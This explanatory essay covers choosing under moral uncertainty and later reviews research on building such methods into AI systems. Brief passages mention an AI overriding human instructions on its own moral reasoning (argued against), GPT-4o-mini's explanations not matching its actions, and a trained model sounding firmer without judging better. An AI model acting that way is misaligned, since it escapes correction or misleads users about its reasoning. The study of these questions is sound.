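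The remedy is to use each theory to score a plan only in the cases where that theory is true. If the standard theory is true, asking leads Rita to bet, which is worth 48. If the risk-averse theory is true, asking leads her to keep the sticker, which is worth 32. The average is 40, so asking is now her best option. In the director's case, the same remedy gives a score of 8.75.

This remedy causes trouble when one of the theories is risk-averse. In another of Russell's cases, Rico can take a guaranteed 23 or a gamble that depends partly on two coin tosses. On the standard theory, the gamble is worth 23 throughout. On the risk-averse theory, it is worth 22 now, but will be worth 24 if the first coin lands heads and 32 if it lands tails. Rico should decline the gamble now, but he would accept it after seeing how the first coin landed, whatever the result. He should therefore refuse to look at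 the coin, even for free. Russell leaves open whether people should stop always valuing moral information or stop always valuing factual information. The agency can avoid this puzzle because its three theories differ on what matters, not on how to treat risk.

### Two published estimates

MacAskill and colleagues apply their formula to a foundation with $10 million. The foundation can buy malaria nets, which provide one year of healthy life for every $100, or campaign against cages for laying hens, which lets 3,800 hens live outside a cage for every $100. Its leader has a credence of 0.99 that leaving the cage does nothing valuable for the hens and 0.01 that it is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year per hen. The nets would provide 100,000 healthy years, compared with an expected 38,000 from the campaign.

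If the leader learned that the hens mattered, the campaign would be worth 3.8 million healthy years, 3.7 million more than the nets. A 1% chance of that gain is worth 37,000 healthy years, which would cost $3.7 million to buy with nets. The leader should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for the answer on top of the $10 million, or about 27% of the $10 million if the budget is fixed. Consulting philosophical opinion is worth about $2.3 million if it is right 90% of the time, about $300,000 if it is right 75% of the time, and nothing at 70%.

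Their other example is a student choosing a forty-year career. As a charity worker she would save a hundred lives abroad, and as a lawyer she would improve the lives of 22 relatives by 30%. She is 95% confident that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as benefits to strangers, and gives the remaining 5% to the view that they matter equally. She should choose law, which has an expected value of 660 units against 595 for charity work. But because there is a 5% chance that this is a very large mistake, she should be willing to spend just over sixteen of the forty years studying ethics if that were the only way to get a certain answer.

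The co-authors invented the credences and don't recommend sixteen years of study. The student might learn most of what she needs in two or three years. A long delay could also close off some careers and would take away the last years of her working life, when she would probably have most influence. The examples show that moral information can be very valuable, but not how often it is. The foundation's result also depends heavily on the comparison between hens and humans. If freeing a hen from a cage were worth a four-thousandth of a healthy year instead of a hundredth, the nets would be the better choice even if hens mattered, so learning whether hens matter would have no value for the decision.

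It is hard to know how reliable philosophical argument is. MacAskill and colleagues suggest looking at how often past study changed one's mind and how much difference the changes made. Christian Tarsney objected that frequent changes of mind may be a sign of overconfidence rather than learning. MacAskill and colleagues reply that overconfidence and self-interest also stop people from changing their minds when they should. The foundation's leader can at least check which way most philosophers lean on animals, but the 2020 survey of philosophers showed no such majority on the director's question.

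### The cost of waiting

Suppose each week of delay loses half a point on every theory because patients go untreated. Learning for certain which theory is true would then justify waiting about five weeks. A source that is right about T1 90% of the time would justify waiting two weeks, and one that is right 75% of the time would justify about four days.

These figures assume that debate will reveal the true theory. If a year of debate had a 5% chance of doing so, and otherwise taught the director nothing, it would be worth about 0.13 points, which is less than the loss from two days' delay. The agency might also lose the money while the director waits. If there were a 20% chance of this happening before the answer came, the expected score would be 0.8 × 8.75 + 0.2 × (−5) = 6.0, slightly worse than choosing B now, even though the director would be certain to learn the truth.

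A delay may also be worse on one theory than on another. If the agency promised to fund the clinic by a certain date, then on T2 a late decision breaks part of the promise. On T1 the delay matters only because people miss treatment. The director should therefore subtract a separate amount for the delay in each column of the table.

The director could still use a later answer without delaying all the spending, by putting half the budget into B now and keeping the other half until the answer arrives. If scores rise in proportion to spending, the first half is worth 3.05 and the second, spent on the programme that the true theory favours, is worth about 4.38. The total of about 7.43 includes half the value of the information, and half the money starts helping people at once. Splitting the budget works less well if half of it is not enough to open a clinic.

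Economists call the extra value of being able to change course later "option value". It gives the director some reason to prefer a one-year contract to a permanent commitment with the same scores. But the one-year contract has this advantage only if someone is likely to learn something useful and the agency will then act on it.

### Proposals for a long reflection

Some philosophers have made a similar proposal for all of humanity. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord suggested that people should first make the world safe from extinction and other permanent catastrophes. Then, before doing anything irreversible, they should hold a "long reflection" on what kind of future would be best.

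The argument for arguing further is mostly about scale. If a choice will shape the next billion years, waiting a century to make it loses only one ten-millionth of that time, so even a tiny improvement in the choice could be worth the wait. Moral error is also common. MacAskill and colleagues point out that past generations did terrible things, such as keeping slaves, partly because of false moral views. They argue that it would be very surprising if ours were the first generation with broadly correct ones. They estimate that the world spends less than 0.05% of its annual economic output on studying what people ought to do, and they consider such research one of the most important moral priorities.

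The economist Robin Hanson has objected that only something like a world government could stop everyone from taking irreversible steps. Such a government might itself become permanent, or block useful change long after the reflection should have ended.

It is also unclear whether more time would bring agreement. In Freivogel's simulations, reflection reduced the number of views but left every question open. MacAskill and colleagues cite Locke's influence on the American Revolution, Mill's on women's suffrage, Marx's on communism and Singer's on the animal rights movement as evidence that moral philosophy makes a difference. These examples are good evidence that philosophers change what people do, but weaker evidence that they bring people closer to the truth, since few readers will think that all four were right.

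A long reflection also does not help with decisions that cannot wait. People who fall ill this year need treatment this year, and a society that postponed its largest choices would still have to set health budgets.

### Disagreement about the methods

The director could instead spend the time on how to choose under moral uncertainty. My Favourite Theory and the most-likely-right rule support A, while MEC, the Borda rule and most versions of bargaining support B. Philosophers have found serious faults in all these methods without agreeing on a replacement, so the director faces the same kind of disagreement about methods as about moral theories.

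Suppose the director has credence 0.40 in My Favourite Theory, 0.35 in MEC and 0.25 in the Borda rule. Following the most credible method leads to A, while adding up the credence in the methods that support each programme leads to B, by 0.60 to 0.40. The director would need a further rule to choose between these two approaches, and could doubt that rule too.

MacAskill and his co-authors would stop at the first level where there are no doubts. They add that any theory must apply even to people who reject it. Even "deal with your doubts however you like" is a rule that someone could disagree with.

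### Stopping when the doubts stop

People rarely feel trapped by this regress in everyday life. Sepielli, in *Should You Look Before You Leap?*, explains this by distinguishing conscious doubts from unconscious ones. He isn't certain enough of the names of a guitar's strings to bet his life on them, but he can play a chord on one without thinking. On a banjo, he has to stop and work it out. People need a rule only when their doubts are conscious, as his are with the banjo, and conscious doubts usually run out after a level or two.

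Sepielli isn't satisfied with this, because losing a doubt does not make an act safer. Suppose a doctor is unsure whether a medicine is safe for a child. If coffee makes the doctor feel confident, the child's parents have no reason to be reassured.

He thinks that going up a level makes people less reckless, though it never removes the risk entirely. A director who follows My Favourite Theory gives no weight to MEC, even if MEC seems quite plausible once they have heard of it. A director who compares the two methods and combines them somehow gives each some weight. They must still trust a way of combining the methods, but this is less reckless than ignoring one of them.

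Sepielli also appeals to a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which he takes to show that gathering more evidence almost always has some value. Russell points out that the theorem applies only to people who are certain that they will maximize expected utility. Someone who doubts the methods does not meet that condition, so the case for examining one more level is weaker than Sepielli suggests.

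### Levels that converge

The economist Philip Trammell has shown that under some conditions the results at successive levels converge on their own. Suppose an option scores 12 on one theory and 0 on another, and the director has credence 0.5 in each. The director is also equally torn between two methods. One takes the average, and the other, more cautious, takes the figure halfway between the average and the lowest score. At level 1 the director applies both methods to 12 and 0. At each later level, the director applies both to the two results from the level before.

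| Level | Averaging method | Cautious method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 4.13 | 3.94 |
| 4 | 4.03 | 3.98 |

Both columns approach 4. If the alternative is certain to be worth 5, the two methods give different verdicts at level 1, since 6 is above 5 and 3 is below it. From level 2 onwards, both rank the alternative higher, so the director can stop there. If the alternative is worth exactly 4, the methods give different verdicts at every level, and only a proof about the whole series shows that the options are tied.

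In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney lists the conditions for the general result. At every level, the person must take only finitely many methods seriously, and each method must score every option on a shared scale. Each method must also be "compromising", meaning that the score it gives an option is strictly between the lowest and highest scores from the level below, unless those are equal. Even then, the person may have to continue beyond an ordinary infinite series of levels. Trammell can avoid that by assuming that the person has the same credences in the same methods at every level, and that small changes in scores never cause sudden jumps in the results.

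These conditions exclude much of what the director is unsure about. My Favourite Theory is not compromising, because it follows one theory and ignores the others. The most-likely-right rule doesn't appear to provide scores. A method that judges every option by its worst score is not compromising either. This matters because if the director gave that method a credence of 0.01 at every level and the averaging method the rest, the example option's score would gradually sink towards 0. This is fanaticism again, caused by a method instead of a moral theory.

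### Holding one rule fixed

Tarsney concludes that at least one rule must apply to people whether or not they believe it. His argument, slightly simplified, is this:

1. A choice is rational only if some correct rule permits it and that rule applies to the person choosing.
2. Suppose that no rule applies to someone who doubts it, unless a higher rule tells them how to handle the doubt.
3. A reasonable person has at least a little doubt about every option at every level.
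4. It follows that no choice is ever rational.
5. But some choices are rational, so the supposition in step 2 is false.

He makes the argument about an ideal reasoner with unlimited time and memory, who can't escape the regress by losing track after the fourth level. He then argues that ordinary people are in the same position. It would be strange if they had to account for doubts that a far more capable reasoner could ignore.

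Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson might take this as support for holding the true moral theory fixed and ignoring moral uncertainty. Tarsney replies with a case from Abelard Podgorski. Someone has credence 0.5 in each of two theories and can take a safe option worth 0 or an uncertain one with two equally likely outcomes. The first outcome is worth 1 on the first theory and −2 on the second. The second outcome is worth −2 on the first theory and 1 on the second. The uncertain option has an expected score of −0.5 on each theory. But suppose the person knows that the first outcome will happen only if the first theory is true, and the second only if the second theory is. The uncertain option is then certain to be worth 1, yet a rule of following the expected score on the true theory would require the person to refuse it.

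Tarsney instead holds fixed the enkratic principle, which requires people to respond appropriately to their beliefs about what they have reason to do. He uses MEC as a simple version of the principle, though he prefers a slightly different version. On this view, the director's doubts about benefits, promises and the worst off affect what it is rational to do, but doubts about rationality do not. Even a director certain of My Favourite Theory should fund B, because that certainty is about rationality, not about how much the patients or the promise matter.

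This ends the regress but doesn't settle which rule the director should hold fixed. Tarsney acknowledges that a version of the principle that allowed more caution about risk would end the regress just as well. A director torn between two such versions learns that one of them applies but not which one. Russell accepts this limit more openly and says that people often cannot know for sure what they should do.

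### When the methods agree closely enough

The regress makes no practical difference when every method the director takes seriously selects the same option. For example, if someone refutes T1, then MEC, the Borda rule and My Favourite Theory all select C, so the director can choose C without deciding which method is correct. The director can also rule out any option that every method rejects, such as spending nothing.

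If the methods disagree, it helps to ask how much the director would lose by using the wrong one. With T1 refuted, C beats B by only 0.5 under MEC, so a director who funded B because another method favored it would not be making a serious mistake by MEC's standard. With all three theories still in the table, B beats A by 2.1, so funding A would be a more serious mistake by that standard.

In that case the director has good reason to trust the methods that favour B. Gustafsson showed that both My Favourite Theory and the most-likely-right rule can lead someone through a series of choices that is worse in expectation on every theory they take seriously. MEC with a fixed scale doesn't have this fault. MEC also favours B unless the director's credence in T1 rises above about 0.61, so small errors in the credences won't change the choice. Another week of argument would probably not change the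 decision either, though none of this proves that B is right.

Further argument is more valuable to someone who will use the same method many times. If the agency sets a similar budget every year for twenty years, a better method could improve all twenty decisions, so a month spent choosing it may be worthwhile even though delaying a single budget by a month is not. The director can fund B now and study the methods before next year's budget.

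## Building these methods into AI systems

Suppose the health agency's director wants a computer program to recommend how to spend the budget. One kind of program calculates a recommendation from theories, credences and scores that people enter. Another kind uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, which can answer questions in ordinary sentences) to work out what each theory implies. Designers can also leave moral theories out, either by giving the program written principles that people with different ethics could all accept, or by having it set out the options and leave the choice to the director.

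### Programs that start with theories and credences

In 2017 Kyle Bogosian proposed building moral uncertainty into intelligent machines, and recommended maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) as the method. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) reports two of his reasons: moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to cooperate, and a machine that follows a single theory will probably judge wrongly when opinion is spread over many. On the director's credences, a program built only on the total-benefit theory (T1) would have a 0.60 chance of following a false theory. But it could still choose the right act much of the time, since false theories often agree with the true one.

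Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, supplied an algorithm and an experiment, neither of which Bogosian had offered. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. They replaced the single reward with a separate score for each theory. Because each move affects which choices the program will face later, a theory's score for a move is the total choiceworthiness likely to follow from it, assuming that the program goes on compromising between the theories.

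They trained their programs in small grid worlds based on the trolley case. The trolley moves one square at a time towards a group of people, and the program can stand on a switch to divert it. In one version, two people are on the side track, and the program can also stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm the program causes and treats pushing as worse than switching.

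| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| Switch to the track with two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing, with X people on the main track | −X | 0 |

Ecoffet and Lehman wrote these scores themselves. They treated the credences as fixed numbers that a designer would choose or take from a survey.

Nash voting, one of their rules, gives each theory a budget of votes for or against actions, weighted by the theory's credence. Training finds the voting strategy that serves each theory best. With a single choice between switching and doing nothing, the theory with more credence always won, however many people were on the main track, because both strategies spent their whole budget on one action. In the three-option version, the program almost never chose the switch, the obvious compromise. Results improved when the strategies had less information.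 The number of people began to matter when one budget had to cover two trolley problems in a row and the size of the second was unknown. The program sometimes compromised when the strategies were trained without information about which rival theory they faced.

Their other rule, variance voting, equalizes the spread of each theory's scores before averaging them. Suppose there are ten people on the main track and the two credences are equal. If we normalize that decision on its own, the switch averages 0.49, doing nothing −0.21 and pushing −0.27. The switch wins when the credence in utilitarianism is between about 0.23 and 0.88. The trained programs likewise chose the switch when the credences were fairly close. Ecoffet and Lehman average the spread over all the situations a program may meet, which is closer to broad normalization than to narrow, so the number of people could affect the result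 even with only two options.

Variance voting, unlike Nash voting, failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option, which scores −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. The program never chose this option, but adding it made the program do nothing in many cases where it had previously switched. If we normalize a single decision with five people on the main track and one on the side track, the program switches when the credence in utilitarianism is above 0.5 without the doomsday option, and above about 0.89 with it. Deleting an option that both theories reject solves the problem here, but they don't see how to extend this fix to more complex cases.

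An advantage of such programs is that people can see these failures. Ecoffet and Lehman could plot the chosen action for each combination of credence and number of people. They also showed how to train a program under many different credences, so that a designer can change them later without retraining it. The drawback is that someone has to write a score for everything that might happen, which is much harder in a hospital than on a simple grid.

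Other researchers have changed where the numbers come from or how the program combines them. Andreia Martinho, Maarten Kroesen and Caspar Chorus, whose work TU Delft describes, used a statistical model that sorts people into classes by the choices they make. They applied it to an imagined world where AI systems decide transport policy, to see whether a morally uncertain system would choose differently from one that was certain. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* uses a procedure from the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson, which considers each way a decision could turn out and asks whether the decision would still seem justified in hindsight. The test case is whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

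Szabo and Modgil adjust the credences to suit the circumstances. In their example, a firefighting robot has to choose between saving a store of insulin and saving an unconscious patient. One of their rules multiplies a credence by a reliability figure, and a more cautious one takes the smaller of the two. If the utilitarian assessment of saving the insulin has a reliability of 0.1, the cautious rule lowers utilitarianism's credence from 0.6 to 0.1 and leaves deontology's at 0.4. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.2 and 0.8. Saving the insulin then averages 0.2 and saving the patient 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. It would do the same with the original credences, which give averages of 0.6 and 1.2.

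They want to adjust for more than computing power. For example, they would lower the credence in rule-based theories when a rule bans vehicles from a park but someone inside needs an ambulance, because nobody had that emergency in mind when writing the rule. A simpler conclusion is that the rule needs an exception, which a deontologist can accept without becoming less confident in deontology.

They also prove that the robot's choice of an option worse on every theory can arise in other cases. Under MEC with either of their adjustment rules, some context leads to such a choice whenever at least one theory gives the worse option a higher score than another theory gives the better one. They ran no experiment to measure how often this would happen. An agency that bought such a program would have good reason to test for it.

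### Language models that apply the theories

A language model can read a description of a case and estimate what a Kantian would say about it, so nobody has to score each option by hand in advance. In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) used such a model to train programs for two simple tasks.

In one task, a robot crosses a grid of 64 squares to fetch milk. The grid also contains five crying babies and six sleeping ones. Entering a crying baby's square soothes the baby, but entering a sleeping baby's square wakes it. The robot first learns the fastest route. Then the language model GPT-4o-mini assesses each possible move from five perspectives: consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, social justice and care ethics (which focuses on relationships and responsibilities for others). For each perspective,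 the model divides a total belief of 1 among the moves. A formula combines the five sets of beliefs into a reward, and the robot trains again, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour.

The robot learned to soothe the crying babies and avoid the sleeping ones almost perfectly, though a simple hand-written reward of +1 and −1 worked better. In the other task, a car on a five-lane road had to avoid collisions, stay in its lane and pick up elderly people trapped in traffic. The hand-written reward led to many rescues but too many collisions and lane changes, and using the perspectives balanced these goals better. Dubey and colleagues also compared this with "human" feedback, which actually came from a program following fixed ethical rules. With that feedback, the car rescued about ten people and had about four collisions. It rescued more people with the language model's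 feedback.

The researchers decided in advance that soothing babies and rescuing people were good, so these results show how well the programs pursued agreed aims, and much less about what to do when theories conflict. Dubey and colleagues plan to ask people to rate the decisions. They recommend the method only for routine, low-stakes tasks.

Some failures were hard to spot from the model's explanations. GPT-4o-mini sometimes wrote that a sleeping baby was to the right and that waking it would go against its moral goals, then chose to go right because the milk was in that direction, even though going up would have brought the robot just as close to it. The larger GPT-4o handled such cases better, and both models are now old, but it is still useful for reviewers to check a model's actions as well as its reasoning.

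The formula that combines the five perspectives comes from engineering, where it merges readings from several sensors. It gives less weight to a sensor that disagrees with the others, because that sensor may be broken, and it treats agreement as extra evidence. If five sources each give 60% to one of two moves, the combined figure is about 88%. This increase makes sense for independent sensors, but incompatible moral theories aren't independent, since at most one of them is true. A consequentialist perspective that disagrees with four similar perspectives would lose influence just by being outnumbered, so the result depends heavily on which five the designers chose. In the tests, the formula mostly did better than a majority vote, an average or taking the highest belief, though not on lane changes.

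Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, objects instead that in this design the moral scores affect how a program pursues its goal but never whether it should pursue it. A weather balloon may be worth launching, for example, but not if the launch would destroy a village's only source of clean water whichever site the program chose. Yaacov also thinks conflicting positions can be morally acceptable in the same case, so he doesn't treat the disagreement as uncertainty about which theory is true.

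Yaacov proposes a program that would build arguments from many moral traditions, discard any that fell below a universal minimum standard, and weigh the rest in each case. In his example, a care-home resident with severe cognitive impairment resists essential treatment. One perspective favours sedation, and another gives reasons against overriding the resident's wishes. By reasoning about both, a robot arrives at light sedation, gentle guidance and reassurance. This is an advantage over averaging, which can only choose from the options on a list. But nobody has yet tested the design, and the universal minimum would itself need moral premises.

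Researchers have also tried to make models better at applying theories. *MoralReason* (2025) trains them to apply utilitarian, deontological or virtue-based reasoning to new cases, using 680 ambiguous scenarios with worked reasoning for each framework. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) pools the judgements of several models, each of which scored 42,501 dilemmas from Reddit between 0 and 1 under five moral theories. It then adjusts models that depart from the estimated collective judgement. This is reasonable if a model has misapplied a theory, but it would be harmful if that model were right and the others shared an error, as models trained on similar text easily could.

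### A test in six languages

In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) let the model choose which moral considerations to use. Their team, which includes the moral philosopher Peter Railton, wrote a list of 37 "grounds", including ethical theories, sources of authority and ways of handling moral uncertainty. The model selects the grounds that seem relevant to a case, then reasons from them in the user's language.

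Their main test contains 1,852 situations in English, Spanish, Chinese, Korean, Hindi and Malay. Each situation comes with descriptions of characters, and the correct answer is yes, no or ambiguous depending on the character's values. In one case, an ethics commission reprimands an Oregon fire chief over wood from trees that off-duty firefighters had cut, and the question is whether punishing him is acceptable. The character values both ethical public service and forgiveness for honest mistakes, so the correct answer is "ambiguous". Before extra training, a model selected ten grounds but explicitly used only two, both favouring punishment, and answered yes.

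The researchers therefore supply the right values through the character, and the test measures how well a model applies them. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and weight each kind of answer equally.

| Model | Original | With grounds in the prompt | With grounds and extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.81 | 58.75 | 62.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.70 | 61.29 | 64.04 |
| Gemma3-4B | 60.95 | 57.11 | 64.75 |

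Adding the grounds to the prompt made little difference to two of the models and harmed the third. The extra training, in which each model learned from its own correct answers to invented cases, helped all three. For Qwen3-4B, training alone gave a score of 61.37, and adding the grounds raised it by only about 1.4 points.

The choice of grounds was also unstable. Agreement was 0.468 between repeated runs of the same model and 0.259 between different models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The considerations that shape an answer may therefore depend on which model is used and vary randomly between runs. After training, the model used 61% of the selected grounds in English, up from 52%, but it sometimes mentioned more grounds without weighing them against each other. Lee and colleagues leave open how a model should reconcile the grounds. The director has the same problem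 with T1 and the duty theory (T2).

### Better arguments and groups of delegates

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether a small model, Gemma-4 4B, would judge better if it learned to argue better. They collected 156 dilemmas from classic literature and used a logic program to check that each contained two duties that nobody could fulfil together. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical perspectives. It wrote eight answers at a time, compared every pair in both orders, and learned from its own verdicts on which was better.

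| What they measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Hedged or indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with whichever party is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but its judgement did not improve. It used words like "must" and "should" much more often, partly because it rewarded them when acting as its own judge. A director reading its advice might easily mistake the firmer tone for better reasoning.

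Designers could also give each theory its own AI delegate and have the delegates debate, as in a moral parliament. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a debate system with a separate adjudicator, whose ethical framework the user can change. This makes an important choice visible, but someone still has to choose the framework.

Discussion between models can also change their verdicts in unwelcome ways. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), after exchanging views for six rounds, groups of identical models approved more readily of breaking a moral norm for a better overall result than the same model did alone. This happened with six different models, and the factors that explain similar shifts in human groups did not account for it. A parliament of AI delegates could therefore favour one theory because of how the delegates talk to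 each other, even if its seats match the director's credences exactly.

### Principles that people can share

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that designers need fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, and don't need to find the true moral theory. He considered three ways to find such principles. One is to look for values that different traditions already share, perhaps including human rights. Another is to ask what people would agree to if they didn't know their own position in society. The third is to combine people's views by a fair voting procedure.

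Such principles might require the health agency to publish its reasons, keep its promises except in an emergency, and never leave the whole budget unspent. Supporters of all three theories could accept them. But the principles don't settle whether the shortage of treatment counts as an emergency, which may be what T1's and T2's supporters disagree about.

AI companies already write similar documents. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to treat ethics as an open subject and to spread its uncertainty over different views instead of adopting one framework. It also ranks support for human oversight above Claude's wider ethical judgement, and lists a few things that Claude must never do. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank instructions mainly by who gives them, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of businesses that build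 products with its models, then the user's. On contested questions, the model should normally describe the main views fairly. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models that ranks human control first.

Such rankings are more practical than an average because nobody has to decide how many points an absolute prohibition is worth; the program never adds it to anything. The reasoning behind them resembles Hare's defence of the surgeon who never considers killing a patient. A model that overrode human instructions whenever its moral reasoning favoured doing so would sometimes act on bad reasoning, and people might be unable to correct it. It may therefore be better to build a model that accepts correction even in the rare case where the correction is mistaken.

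But putting human control first is a moral position, and people can reject it. Someone who thinks an order is gravely wrong will not accept human control as a good enough reason for the program to obey it. It also matters which humans are in control. A rule that favours the company will affect everyone else differently from one that favours the paying business or the user. Those affected include animals and future people, who cannot give instructions. Even the search for principles that everyone can accept depends on who is included.

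According to *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026), a model that has to make such choices cannot avoid committing itself to a fundamental ethical framework. The paper's example is a city council that can afford either to upgrade an outdated hospital or to clean up a polluted river. The claim goes too far. A program that recommends the hospital has made a moral choice, but many theories are compatible with that choice, so it doesn't identify a theory behind it. In the 2020 survey, for example, about twice as many philosophers said they would switch the trolley as said they favoured consequentialism.

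### Leaving the choice to people

A program can also help someone decide without deciding for them. Szabo and Modgil imagine an assistant that plans a holiday for Sally, who prefers Malaga to Lanzarote because the trip has a smaller carbon footprint. The assistant reminds her that she has insisted on good-value hotels before, which would favour Lanzarote. She replies that she will hardly be in the hotel, so the environment matters more this time, and the assistant remembers her answer. Sally supplies the theories and their weights, and can change her mind when she hears an argument.

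This works best when the decision mainly affects the person making it. If the director makes the final choice, patients who would have preferred another programme still have to live with the result. The AI system also influences the choice through the options it lists and the objections it mentions.

A program also has to recognise that a decision is difficult before it can hand it back. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared how language models and people chose which patient should receive a donated kidney. People often chose to toss a coin when the case was closely balanced, but the models rarely did. A doctor using such a model might not realise that many people would have hesitated.

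### Comparing the approaches

| | Explicit theories and credences | A language model applies theories | Shared principles or human choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the theories? | The designer | The designer writes a list, and the model may select from it | Nobody has to, though the principles may favour some theories |
| Who sets the credences? | The designer or a survey | Often nobody, because a formula or the model sets the weights | Nobody, unless the user chooses to |
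| Who supplies the scores? | The designer | The model | Nobody, but the authors may rank the principles |
| How does failure show? | The action changes at an odd point when someone varies the numbers | The answer changes with the wording, or the action doesn't match the reasoning | Principles conflict, give no answer, or leave the decision to someone who shouldn't have it |

Explicit numbers suit a narrow decision that an organisation makes repeatedly, such as an annual health budget. The director can see why the software chose the mixed programme (B) and can dispute any score in the table. A language model is more useful when cases vary too much to score in advance, and it may raise a consideration the director forgot. But it can also produce a plausible score for almost anything, so its scores deserve less trust than their precision suggests.

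In both designs, the designer settles a great deal by choosing the theories, before anyone presents a case. Dubey and colleagues' five perspectives leave out contractualism, for example, and Ecoffet and Lehman use only two theories. Written principles don't require a list of theories, but their order and wording involve a similar choice that is harder to see. For a general assistant, which has to answer strangers with very different moral views, shared principles seem the best default, with the other two approaches as aids to reasoning. A company can at least publish the principles for people to criticise. For the agency, where one public body is responsible and the options are clear, an explicit table may be better.

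### One method in millions of conversations

A director who chooses badly affects one agency, but a language model may give the same advice to millions of people. Suppose a million people face the same dilemma, and option X has a 60% chance of being right. If each person consulted a different adviser, and each adviser independently had a 60% chance of being right, about 600,000 people would get good advice. If one model recommends X to everyone, the expected number is still 600,000, but the actual number is either a million or zero.

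Human advisers are only partly independent, but they disagree more than copies of one model do, which helps people notice mistakes. A copied method can also remove minority views completely. If 4% of human advisers hold some unusual moral view, people will hear it now and then, but a model that gives the view a credence of 0.04 and ignores theories below 0.05 will never act on it. If the model instead chose a theory at random in proportion to credence, it would sometimes act on the view, but two people with the same problem could get different advice for no reason that either could accept.

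Running many copies of a model also makes bargaining between moral theories harder. An assistant that treats every conversation separately has no other question on which to offset a concession to one theory, so it faces the problem of small worlds each time. Keeping a record of concessions across conversations would solve this, but then the answer one user gets would depend on what the model had told someone else.

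Surveys may also become less useful as a source of credences. If people learn some of their moral opinions from a model, and designers then survey those people to set the next model's credences, the survey partly measures the earlier model's influence. The designers could mistake that influence for growing agreement.

Using one method everywhere has advantages. It treats similar cases alike, and when someone finds a mistake, the company can correct every copy at once. Research is also worth more. Learning which of the three theories was true was worth at most 2.65 points to the director for one budget, but it would be worth up to 2,650 to a program that set a thousand similar budgets. A company therefore has much more reason than a single agency to keep studying the problem and to make its method easy to change.

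### Checks a reviewer could run

A reviewer can change one of a program's assumptions, keep the facts of the case the same, and see whether the recommended action changes. The reviewer doesn't need to know which moral theory is true to do this.

**Credences and scales.** Under MEC, the agency still chooses B after a fairly large change in either the credences or the scales. B wins if the credence in T1 rises from 0.40 to 0.45. Doubling T1's scores instead also leaves B ahead of treating the most people (A), by 8.5 to 8.0. But with both changes, A wins by 9.0 to about 8.8. A reviewer who tested the assumptions one at a time would have missed this, so it is worth varying them together.

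**Wording.** The reviewer can rephrase the case, reverse the order of the options, or tell the story from the other party's side. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) cites a 2022 study in which researchers reversed models' moral verdicts by rewording cases without changing their moral content. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) applies this kind of test to whole frameworks, checking whether a model told to take one ethical stance applies it coherently when the prompt varies but the underlying conflict stays the same.

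A program that always gave the same answer would pass all these tests, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. The reviewer should therefore also change details that ought to affect the answer. If a program recommends the promised clinic because of the promise, the reviewer can add that the clinic has released the agency from that promise. The program should then change its recommendation or have another good reason for keeping it.

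The reviewer can change the list of theories by removing one, adding one that the designers left out, or splitting one into two versions that agree about the case. Splitting a theory should not change the result. If it does, the program is responding to how someone wrote the list. Adding a theory may properly change the result, but the reviewer should ask whether the new theory deserves that much influence or has it only because of a very large score. It also helps to add an option that every theory ranks below another. The program should never choose that option, and adding it should not change the choice between the others.

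If the program has no credences to vary, the reviewer can swap the order of two principles or remove one. The reviewer can also change who gives the instruction, to see whether the program would help a user do something it would refuse to do for the company, or the reverse. If the program hands difficult cases back to people, the reviewer can include some cases on which people are closely divided and count how many of them it hands back.

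If the agency's program switches from B to A when T1 gains a little credence and its scores double, the recommendation depends on a judgement that the program can't make for the director. The switch doesn't prove that B was wrong, but the report to the director should name that judgement and give the figures at which the choice changes.
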